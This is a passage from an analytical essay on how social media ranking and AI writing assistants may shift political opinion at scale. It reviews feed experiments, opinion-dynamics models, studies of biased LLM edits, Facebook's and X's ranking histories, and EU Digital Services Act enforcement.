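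People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, an increase of about a tenth. If X had tuned its feed perfectly to hold attention, any change should have reduced the time people spent there. Platforms may therefore have some room to change their rankings without losing users, though Diverse Approval did reduce time on X.

The altered feeds also left people with slightly worse experiences. The researchers asked whether participants had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News reduced polarisation but made the platforms less pleasant. Bad news can upset people, as can posts that contradict their expectations of a political side.

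Two features of the design probably made the effects smaller. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent about nine minutes a day on the three sites. Just over half of them reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total, so most of their scrolling probably happened on phones, where their feeds were unaltered. The rankings also started at different times, so participants had used their new feeds for only three to four months when they answered the last survey.

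About 17,000 people installed the extension, but many soon removed it, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. People with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group, so comparing the two groups is probably fair. But those who finished may be unusually patient, and they may not respond to a feed as other people do.

### Effects on people outside the sample

All these experiments compare people in the same society. As Milli and colleagues point out about the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram, such comparisons miss any change that ranking causes in what people post. They also miss effects that spread beyond the platforms. For example, if ranking led a television host to adopt the angry style that does well online, people with either kind of feed could watch the programme and become angrier. The difference between the two groups would then be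 zero, however strong the effect was.

An effect can also pass from one person to another. For example, a man whose feed becomes calmer may stop sending furious articles to his sister. If she isn't in the experiment, researchers don't record the change in her. If she is in the control group, her attitudes move in the same direction as his, and the measured effect shrinks. Most participants had also used ranked feeds for years before the experiments, and randomly assigning them feeds in 2020 or 2024 can't show how those years affected them.

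Stray and colleagues expect that changing the ranking for every user of a platform would have a larger effect than the one they measured. They argue that less polarised people share less polarising posts, and that writers and politicians would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts. The forecast is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it.

The gap does not by itself show that an effect exists, because an experiment that cannot detect an effect will give the same result whether the effect is large or absent. Spillovers might also work in the other direction. A person who spends the evening reading hostile posts may talk about politics so much that her friends lose interest in it, and hostile talk that leaves one platform may move to another. Explaining every null result by effects outside the sample makes the claim untestable.

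Researchers could narrow the gap by comparing places instead of people. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone in some cities but not in others, the results would include the effects of conversations between neighbours and of changes in what local people post. They would still miss effects on national politics and the national press. No platform has published such an experiment on political attitudes.

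Historical trends provide rougher evidence than experiments. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, according to Stray and colleagues, but Facebook launched its News Feed only in 2006 and Twitter did not start ranking posts until 2016. Ranking therefore can't have started the trend, although it may have helped keep it going when it would otherwise have slowed.

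### How much of premise 1 the experiments support

The experiments firmly support the part of premise 1 about what people see. In every experiment, changing the ranking changed which posts appeared, often by a large amount. Ranking also affects some of what people do on a platform, including how long they stay and perhaps whom they follow.

The ranking of a feed can shift some political opinions and feelings by small average amounts, for at least some of its users. The experiments that changed attitudes produced shifts of roughly 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations, or about two degrees on the thermometer. These experiments do not support the stronger claim that feeds largely determine political views. Party loyalty did not change when researchers switched X's algorithm on or off, and broad changes to Facebook's feed left many attitudes unchanged.

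Even the modest version should be treated with caution, because the argument about unintended government concerns rankings that platforms actually use. Piccardi's and Stray's teams tested rankings they wrote themselves, so their results show what ranking can do. Only Gauthier and colleagues found that a platform's ordinary algorithm changed political opinions, and that finding depends on 1,206 people who had chosen to avoid the algorithm.

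## How small effects on individuals become collective outcomes

A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in one person's opinions matters little by itself. Premise 3 is that many such shifts together affect collective decisions. This could happen because people copy one another, or because a single source moves many people's opinions in the same direction.

### Eight versions of one music market

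*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment on people copying each other's choices. The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 pop songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", where every count started at zero and included only downloads by visitors in the same world.

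In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits than they were among people who chose independently, and the hits differed from world to world. Songs that independent listeners liked a great deal seldom flopped, and songs they disliked seldom became hits, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. Since the songs and the kind of listener were the same in every world, the differences must have come from chance and copying. A few early visitors happened to download one song more than another, some later visitors followed them, and the lead grew, though each visitor chose freely and nobody decided which song would win.

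The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they arranged the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, they gave visitors who saw the download counts a single list sorted from most to least downloaded, which is a very simple ranking algorithm. With the list, success became more unequal and harder to predict. The list made the counts more noticeable and also put popular songs where people would look first, so the comparison doesn't separate these effects. But the counts had some influence even in the grid, so a chronological feed that displays likes could also produce accidental hits, though probably fewer.

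*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the songs' apparent popularity so that unpopular songs looked like the favourites. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but this did not hold for the market as a whole.

Political opinions might be harder to sway than opinions of unknown songs, which commit a person to very little. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) tested this with the same design. In one version, 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans judged 20 statements on subjects such as robot lawyers and cryptocurrency, chosen because neither party had a firm position on them. Participants were divided into ten worlds of about 230 people, and in eight of these they could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to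 agree with each statement.

This information more than doubled the gap between the parties. Chance largely determined which party took which side. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive in some worlds and Republicans in others. The answers of the first ten people explained about 45 per cent of the variation in how the parties later divided, while the views of people who had answered independently explained only about 3 per cent.

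The design encouraged people to follow their party by displaying statements in party colours and asking participants to answer "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". It also avoided familiar issues, so the result gives no reason to expect that ten early answers would make the parties swap sides on abortion. The result applies best to new controversies. It suggests that a division on such an issue may start by accident, even if it later looks like a matter of principle.

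### How far a steady push moves a population

Theorists use averaging models to study how far a constant influence, such as a chatbot with a slight political leaning, would move a whole population, which these experiments don't show. Morris DeGroot published the classic version in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and in each round she replaces it with a weighted average of her own opinion and other people's. The weights represent how much she trusts each person, and they add up to 1. If Ann is at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, Ben is at 70, and each gives the other half the weight, both move to 50. In a larger network that connects everyone, repeated averaging normally ends in consensus.

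Now suppose everybody also consults the same chatbot, which has a fixed view, m, and a weight of 0.05 in each person's average. People start at 40 on average, and m is 60. Influence among people is balanced, which means that nobody's opinion carries more weight in total than anyone else's. Conversation between people then leaves their average where it was, and only the chatbot moves it:

new average = (0.95 × old average) + (0.05 × m)

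The 20-point gap shrinks to 19 points after one round, to about 10 after 14 rounds and to less than 1 after 59. Eventually it vanishes, so a source with a twentieth of the influence determines everyone's opinion. A chatbot with a weight of 0.01 would have the same effect, but more slowly.

That happens because people in DeGroot's model have no lasting attachment to what they first thought. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a version in which people always keep some weight on their starting view. If that weight is 0.20, other people's opinions get the remaining 0.75:

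new average = (0.20 × starting average) + (0.05 × m) + (0.75 × old average)

The average stops moving at 44, where the old and new values are equal. The population has moved only a fifth of the way to the chatbot's view. In general, this fraction is the chatbot's weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weight on starting views.

| Weight on starting view | Share of the distance to m | Final average |
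|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60.0 |
| 0.01 | 83% | 56.7 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 50.0 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 44.0 |
| 0.50 | 9% | 41.8 |

The same chatbot can therefore dominate public opinion or barely affect it, depending on how stubborn people are. Researchers have to measure that stubbornness, which probably differs between topics such as a new tax proposal and the existence of God. They would also have to find out how long a round lasts, because fourteen rounds could mean two weeks of daily conversation or several election cycles.

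It is also uncertain whether people behave as these models assume. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes the Friedkin–Johnsen model as empirically validated and cites studies of settings including small groups, book clubs and the Paris climate agreement negotiations. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence from real social settings as limited, because data on people's behaviour are slow and expensive to collect. These judgments are compatible, since a model that fits a book club may not fit a platform with a billion users.

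### Shared and scattered influence

The chatbot in the example succeeds because it pushes everyone towards the same point. Suppose instead that an influence changes one vote in a hundred in an evenly divided electorate of a million. (An opinion shift of 0.03 standard deviations, at the low end of those found in the feed experiments, would do roughly that if votes followed opinions.) The effect on the individual voter is the same size whichever way the votes change, but the effect on the margin depends on whether they change in the same direction. If each of the 10,000 changed votes is equally likely to go either way, they nearly cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 200 votes. If they all go the same way, it moves by 20,000, enough to reverse a result of 50.5 to 49.5 per cent.

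The influence doesn't have to be uniform to have this effect. Suppose people's opinions shift up or down with no bias on average, and the shifts of any two people have a correlation of just 0.01. Averaging over many people cancels most of the independent part of their shifts but not the shared part, so the average opinion of a million people will typically move about a tenth as far as a single person's. With no correlation, it would move only a thousandth as far.

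Arguments between friends mostly push people in different directions. A chatbot or writing assistant could push many people in the same direction, because the same few models serve so many users. This depends on whether the models lean consistently one way and whether that lean influences the people who use them.

### Whether assistants lean the same way

To test which way language models lean, Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models from five families edit posts that people had written on contested topics such as gun control, abortion and nuclear energy. They instructed the models to preserve the writer's meaning, then used software to score the original and edited posts from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side, since users would be unlikely to publish an edit that contradicted them.

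Even these edits leaned in consistent directions. On average, one of Google's Gemma models made tweets about feminism more favourable to it, and did the same for every other topic in the set except atheism. The other model families mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because they were trained on much the same internet text. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the lean may be a general tendency towards positive wording rather than a political position. The study involved no human readers, and its scoring software may have made mistakes.

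*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured readers' impressions directly. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote short paragraphs on three political proposals. Mid-2025 versions of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another paragraph from the writer's notes, full text or rating of the proposal, and the writer could edit the result. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI was involved.

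When writers used AI, readers judged them to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. The writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated. No two of the three models distorted any quality significantly in opposite directions. The writers could correct the AI paragraphs, but they edited fewer than a quarter of them, and they preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

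In a further test with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points for the AI-assisted paragraphs that most distorted the writer's apparent character, and there was none for those that distorted it little.

These results are good evidence of shared influence on people, but the shared part is mainly style. An assistant that makes everybody sound more extreme pushes supporters and opponents of a policy in opposite directions. If the sides are equal, average opinion may stay where it is while the apparent distance between them grows. This collective effect differs from the drift towards a single view that the averaging models describe.

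This effect can last even if nobody wants it. When Röttger and colleagues made the software choose drafts closer to the writer's real position, the exaggeration fell by about half. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59, because the more faithful drafts sounded less clear and confident. Warning writers about the distortions had no reliable effect on what they chose. A company that trains its models on users' preferences would therefore have little reason to fix the problem.

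### What simulated populations do with a biased assistant

Tsirtsis and colleagues used the Friedkin–Johnsen model to work out how biased edits might affect a whole network. In their version, an assistant edits posts before others read them, and each edit moves the post's opinion partway towards what the assistant treats as neutral. The assistant then acts like an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes and who influences everyone.

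If everybody is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, the final shift in average opinion equals the bias of a single round of edits multiplied by:

(1 − s) ÷ (s + (1 − s) × p)

Here s is the weight on starting views, and p is the fraction of the distance to the assistant's neutral point that each edit covers. In the earlier example, s is 0.20 and p is one sixteenth. One round of edits moves the average post by 1.25 points and the multiplier is 3.2, so the final shift is again 4 points. When edits are very slight, the multiplier is close to (1 − s) ÷ s, which is about 4 when s is 0.20 and about 1 when s is 0.50. When s is above 0.50, the multiplier is below 1, so conversation weakens the assistant's bias.

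The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million links. They estimated the edits from how Gemma edited actual posts, and in one set of runs 60 per cent of users adopted the assistant. On abortion, average opinion moved in the direction of the assistant's bias by up to 8.9 times the bias of one round of edits. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn, and largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the assistant favoured the smaller side.

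The network and the edits came from real data, but the users' opinions and stubbornness were invented, so the figure of 8.9 does not forecast what would happen on Twitter. The model also assumes that readers absorb the bias in an edited post just as they absorb the writer's own opinion. Röttger's readers did respond to AI-assisted text, but each read a paragraph once, and nobody followed them through weeks of conversation. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study on a real platform.

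In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, with language models playing every participant. Each participant had a profile, rated a statement from strongly agree to strongly disagree, gave a reason, and remembered the last four exchanges. In some runs, participants also consulted an assistant instructed to agree with them, disagree, or stay neutral.

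After seven further rounds, the researchers compared the average ratings with those of groups that had no assistant. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant changed the average by 0.069 points on the five-point scale. One that disagreed changed it by 0.123, or by 0.211 if it also knew the person's profile. Knowing the profile made little difference if the assistant stayed neutral. The neutral assistant had a larger effect in groups of similar people (0.123 points), apparently because it kept them from moving to extreme positions.

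The shifts are small, and the measure doesn't capture their direction, so they don't establish a common drift across statements. The simulated people were also language models, which may be unusually easy for other language models to persuade. Grisold and Schneider use the results only to generate hypotheses for research on people. The most useful hypothesis is that a shared assistant could moderate the views of a like-minded group, a possibility that the usual worry about echo chambers leaves out.

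### Uniform language and narrower topics

An assistant can also make people more alike by influencing which subjects they think of, without changing what they are for or against. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some people wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant to take either a positive or a critical view.

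People whose assistant criticized social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people whose assistant praised it wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone. In interviews, 19 other writers said they felt in control because they could reject any suggestion. But a rejected suggestion could still set the topic. One participant whose assistant kept praising social media started writing rebuttals of its points. Because the researchers made the assistant opinionated on purpose, the study shows how suggestions spread into essays but doesn't measure how much ordinary assistants narrow the range of topics.

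Ordinary models return to the same few ideas, at least about climate change. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families for the best or most promising climate solutions, using 64 wordings 50 times each. They compared "base" models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to be helpful assistants. The odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the large assistant versions as in the smaller base models. Social and political change and alternative economic systems came up less often. On poverty, the further training favoured universal basic income and retraining over reform of landlords or pensions.

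The study measured answers, not their effect on people. Some narrowing is also desirable, since base models produce irrelevant and sometimes toxic text. Still, a million people asking a chatbot for the best climate policy would get less varied answers than if each asked a different neighbour. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of chatbot research, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this problem to chatbots giving one finished answer in a single voice. They propose interfaces that present several characters with different views, but have not tested whether this would help.

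Uniform language differs from uniform opinion, because people can write in the same style and still disagree strongly. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models uniform language with averages similar to DeGroot's. Differences in style disappear if all writers fully adopt the style of one shared language model, but some variety remains if they keep some weight on their own preferred styles, as it does for opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

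The researchers also explain why writers might conform more than is good for them collectively. A scientist who uses the standard style gets clearer prose and perhaps kinder reviewers. Her colleagues lose a distinctive voice, but because the loss is theirs, she has no reason to consider it. Writers can each act sensibly and still produce a literature more uniform than they would have wanted. The argument is theoretical, and the size of the loss depends on how much readers value variety, which the researchers did not measure.

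### Whether opposing influences cancel out

Critics can reply that nobody hears from only one source. People use rival chatbots and feeds, read newspapers and argue with relatives. Software also increasingly gives each person something different. If these influences push people in different directions, premise 3 fails.

The averaging models partly support this reply, because in them competition protects people if the competitors really differ. Several fixed sources have the same effect on average opinion as a single source at their weighted average. Suppose the chatbot at 60 has a weight of 0.03 and a rival at 20 has a weight of 0.02. Together they act like one chatbot at 44 with a weight of 0.05. With a weight of 0.20 on starting views, the population moves from 40 to 40.8. If one chatbot at 60 had the full weight of 0.05, the population would move to 44.

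AI companies' products often lean the same way, judging by the British writing experiment and the tests of edited posts. The clearest exception is Grok, the chatbot on X. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature and applied it to 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported the writer's position about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. Gemma's edits had leaned the other way. Explaining a post is a different task from editing one, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that rival products can offset one another. That offset may be fragile, because Grok's bias was no longer significant once the researchers removed one line of X's instructions.

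Personalisation can shift opinion in different directions in different groups, rather than in one direction nationwide. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model to include a recommender and creators who adapt to their audiences. When the recommender in the model only matched content to each user's views, opinions gathered into separate clusters. The average may hardly move, but people within a cluster still move together. If the clusters coincide with constituencies, opposite shifts could cancel out in the national vote and still change who wins individual seats.

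Different messages can also lead people to the same opinion. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, added confirmation bias to DeGroot's model, so that people discount recommendations far from what they already believe. Sending everyone the same strong message could then backfire and leave the population well short of the target opinion. Recommendations adjusted to each person's current opinion brought everybody to the target in steps they would accept. This result is about modelled people and requires a planner with a target. But it means that differences in what people see don't prove that their opinions are heading in different directions.

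The reply also depends on people responding independently to scattered influences. In the music market, later visitors could see what earlier ones had done, so small, random differences between early visitors grew into different hits. Ranked feeds, counts of likes and lists of trending topics also show people what others have done, so chance differences can grow there too, even if nothing pushes everyone in one direction.

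## Whether anyone is in control

Nobody chose which songs became hits in the music market, but the researchers could have hidden the download counts at any time. Whether they controlled the result depends on what control means. The same ambiguity affects premise 4, that nobody effectively controls what ranking systems do to society. Controlling a result can mean intending it, foreseeing it, being able to change it or having to answer for it, for instance to a court or the voters. A person can meet some of these conditions and not others. A weather forecaster foresees a storm but can't stop it. A minister may have to resign over a clerk's mistake that she neither intended nor foresaw.

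### Two feeds with the same slant

Suppose a city is deciding whether to close its high street to cars, and residents use two social platforms. They write equal numbers of posts for and against the closure, but on both platforms seven in ten posts at the top of the feed are against it. On the first platform, an editor who owns a car park secretly moves the opposing posts up. On the second platform, nobody at the company has heard of the street. Its software ranks posts by expected clicks, and the angry posts against the closure get more clicks.

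If the two feeds show the same posts in the same order, a resident who reads either one for a month sees the same arguments. Her opinion should shift by the same amount, because she doesn't know who or what arranged the posts. If she found out that the editor had arranged them, she would have good reason to distrust everything else he handles and to feel that he had used her. The click-ranked feed would show her only what her neighbours click on, which is weak evidence of what they think.

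The feeds would also diverge over time. If supporters of the closure started to write livelier posts, the second feed would shift in their favor, while the editor would look for new ways to bury those posts. But the editor cares only about parking, whereas click ranking can favor one side on any subject where that side attracts more clicks. It may therefore affect many more decisions, though with no consistent purpose.

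The editor is clearly to blame for the first slant, as is any colleague who knew about it. At the second company, blame depends on what the managers know. At first, perhaps nobody could have expected the slant. If a researcher shows the managers the slant and they keep the ranking because clicks bring in money, they have accepted it, even if they would rather not have it. A company that avoids checking is also at fault, though less clearly.

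The first company could end its slant by dismissing the editor, and a law against secret editorial interference would apply. The second company has no culprit to dismiss and has broken no such law. It could rank posts by something other than clicks, but the new target might favour another side on another subject, so somebody would have to measure the feed again after every change.

A mixed case is also possible. The owner of the second platform could learn of the slant, like it and leave it alone. The owner would then want the result but would have done nothing to produce it. An investigator would need internal messages or staff testimony to tell this platform from the other two.

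### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. The head of News Feed described the aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed* (Mosseri, 2018) as more connection with people and less consumption of media in isolation. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing was worse for well-being, and predicted that users would spend less time on the site. At the end of the month, he reported that changes to the feed had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, according to *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018).

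The company also had a less publicised motive. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new ranking was meant to reverse the decline, and it slowed the fall in comments. In tests that August, it also mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day.

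Under an internal point system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One BuzzFeed list, of things that white people are guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments. Many were from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing the list. If every comment had earned the full 30 points, together they would have counted as much as 480,000 likes.

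Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it earned comments and reshares, and that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019 they reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works".

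This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much of the anger the ranking caused. BuzzFeed was losing traffic and wanted the formula changed, and party staff may prefer to blame an algorithm for a campaign they would have run anyway. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on public Spanish Facebook pages about politics. But the 15 months it covers began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier under any ranking. Still, the Polish account is about the tone of posts, which the study of American candidates' choice of topics did not examine.

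Among other remedies, Facebook's staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were predicted to draw comments or shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing the boost for posts about civic matters and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. When a team led by Anna Stepanov proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but Stepanov's account of the meeting included a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stood for meaningful social interactions. In August 2021, Facebook said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

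Facebook officials may have become less willing to act for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), Eli Pariser, an activist who had talked to them about polarisation, describes a period of sincere self-examination after the 2016 election. He says the mood began to change after March 2018, when the press revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of users. By his account, officials came to feel that the media would hate the company whatever it did.

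The documents contain no sign that anyone at Facebook wanted angrier politics, and the company doesn't seem to have expected it. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become so complex that Facebook didn't understand how the change might backfire. Facebook was better at forecasting things it routinely measured, and correctly predicted that people would spend less time on the site and that publishers would lose traffic.

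Some outsiders nevertheless believed Facebook had a political plan. Brad Parscale, digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, thought "healthy" was a cover for reducing the spread of conservative videos. He said Facebook told Republican leaders in June 2018 that the changes were meant to counter misinformation. So the company did have some intentions about political content, though it did not intend the result its researchers later described.

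By 2019 at the latest, Facebook knew enough about the problem for its own staff to propose specific changes. It could make those changes, and did for some subjects and in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. From then on, the ranking used elsewhere resembled the click-ranked feed after the managers had seen the research. Facebook had not sought the effect, but it kept a setting it had been warned about because changing it might reduce engagement.

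### X before and after its sale

An owner who intervenes personally is closer to the secret editor. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Musk was angry that President Joe Biden's tweet about the Super Bowl had got more views than his own. According to the newsletter, engineers worked through the night, after which the software boosted Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. Musk denied that his posts had received more than normal reach.

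Outside researchers have also looked for signs of intervention. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, found that engagement with Musk's posts jumped in mid-July 2024 relative to engagement with other prominent accounts. Musk endorsed Trump at that time, on the day a gunman shot at Trump. Both events would have drawn attention to Musk's posts anyway, so the jump doesn't establish that anyone altered the ranking.

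The feed's tilt towards the right is older than Musk's ownership. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, most of whom worked at Twitter, used this group to compare how widely politicians' tweets spread with and without ranking (*Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, 2022). In six of the seven countries they studied, all except Germany, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In the United States, ranking also favoured right-leaning news outlets.

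Twitter published the finding in 2021 and said it did not know the cause, even though it had full access to the code and data. Its managers evidently hadn't planned the slant, and they had no obvious wish to help conservatives, many of whom accused the company of suppressing them. The finding is better evidence for premise 4 than the later audits of X because it comes from inside the company and from a period when the owners had no clear motive for the slant.

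The earlier slant doesn't rule out Musk's influence, however. Gauthier's team found that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, and the audit of values by Epstein and colleagues found a tilt towards order and tradition in 2024. Neither used the same measure as the Twitter study, so we can't tell from their results whether the slant grew after the sale. Musk might have strengthened it, or he might have liked it and left it alone.

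If Platformer's report is correct, a platform's owner can control an account's reach quite precisely. Engineers can increase it overnight because the software sets it almost directly. Changing what readers believe is much harder, since that also depends on how they respond and on what everyone else posts.

### How much users can choose

Users can control part of what they see by choosing a different feed, but few do when the choice is hard to find. In the spring of 2016, about 2 per cent of users opted out of Twitter's new ranked timeline, according to The Verge Today's *Twitter algorithmic timeline opt out rate*, which reproduces a report from the time. Ranking was on by default, the switch was several steps deep in the settings, and some users may not have noticed the change. Twitter nonetheless presented the low rate, alongside higher engagement, as a sign that people liked the new timeline.

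By 2023, when X let people choose between the two feeds, about a quarter of the active American users in Gauthier's experiment used the chronological one. The samples differ too much to prove that an easier choice caused the difference. A quarter is still well below the 46 per cent of Americans who told YouGov they preferred chronological feeds. Some of those surveyed may rarely use social media, and others may like the idea of a chronological feed more than the feed itself. Many people also keep the default setting a company chooses.

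Companies can make people more likely to stay with a ranked feed. According to the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling but didn't let users set one as the default (*We filed a complaint against Meta*, 2025). Anyone who wanted to avoid the ranked feed had to keep choosing the alternative. Low use of such an option is weak evidence of what people would choose if the company remembered their choice.

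Even a user who can switch permanently gets only limited control. She may still follow accounts that the algorithm introduced her to, and the people she follows may still write posts to suit it. A feed's effect on an election depends on what millions of other people see, which she can't change by choosing her own feed.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes duties on companies whether or not they intend harm. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and to make any choice between systems easy to reach. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer an option without profiling. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", including harm to public debate and elections, and to consider how their recommenders contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. A company can therefore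 break the law by failing to look for a risk, or by finding one and doing too little about it.

The duty to offer a choice has already changed one company's product. On 2 October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled for Bits of Freedom against Meta. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that Meta had breached Article 27 because the setting for a feed without profiling was too hard to reach. Meta changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026 and appealed (DSA Observatory, *Ineffective by design*, 2026). In March 2026 EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, made a similar complaint about YouTube (EDRi, 2026).

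Enforcement of the duties on systemic risk is less advanced. In February 2026 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. The Commission wanted TikTok to change features such as endless scrolling and to adapt its recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". A fine can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If TikTok's parent, ByteDance, took in the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025, the maximum would be about $11 billion.

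In July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram, partly over their personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). On 6 November it made a preliminary finding about the sequence of videos on TikTok's main page, objecting that a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok again rejected the findings, this time calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

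A company can have a control without showing that it works. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's own risk report for 2025. TikTok uses "dispersion models" to break up runs of similar videos that are acceptable individually but may do harm when people watch many of them. The report doesn't specify how much repetition the models allow. As evidence that the remaining risk is only medium, it cites removals of videos that break the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models deal with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether users still get repeated videos on the same theme.

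X was fined €120 million in December 2025, but over transparency, according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026). The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports. The Commission's announcement *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* describes a separate investigation into the risks of X's recommender, which the Commission opened in December 2023 and widened in January 2026. The investigation now includes X's move to a recommender based on Grok, according to the news site IT-Online.

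In its most recent step, on 3 December 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements. Meta can examine the evidence and reply before any final decision (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The findings against TikTok and Meta over their recommenders are also preliminary and concern compulsive use and mental health. A case about political opinion would be harder to prove, because the measured effects are small and the Commission would have to show what a reasonable company should have done about them.

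European law therefore makes the largest platforms accountable and pushes them to foresee what their feeds do. It gives the state less control in the other senses. The Commission can demand a better risk assessment and fine a company that refuses, but it doesn't set the ranking weights, and it knows less than the company about what changing them would do. There is also good reason to limit the Commission's power, because a government that could choose the political effect of a feed would be in the position of the secret editor.

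### Whether "the algorithm" is an excuse

Critics object that saying a system has no controller excuses the people who profit from it. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who studies recommender systems, told the journalist Kyle Chayka, "The Facebook algorithm doesn't exist; Facebook exists." On this view, "the algorithm" is a name for the company's decisions. Munger (2024), in *“The Algorithm” is the only critique of “The Algorithm”*, quotes the remark from Chayka's book *Filterworld*.

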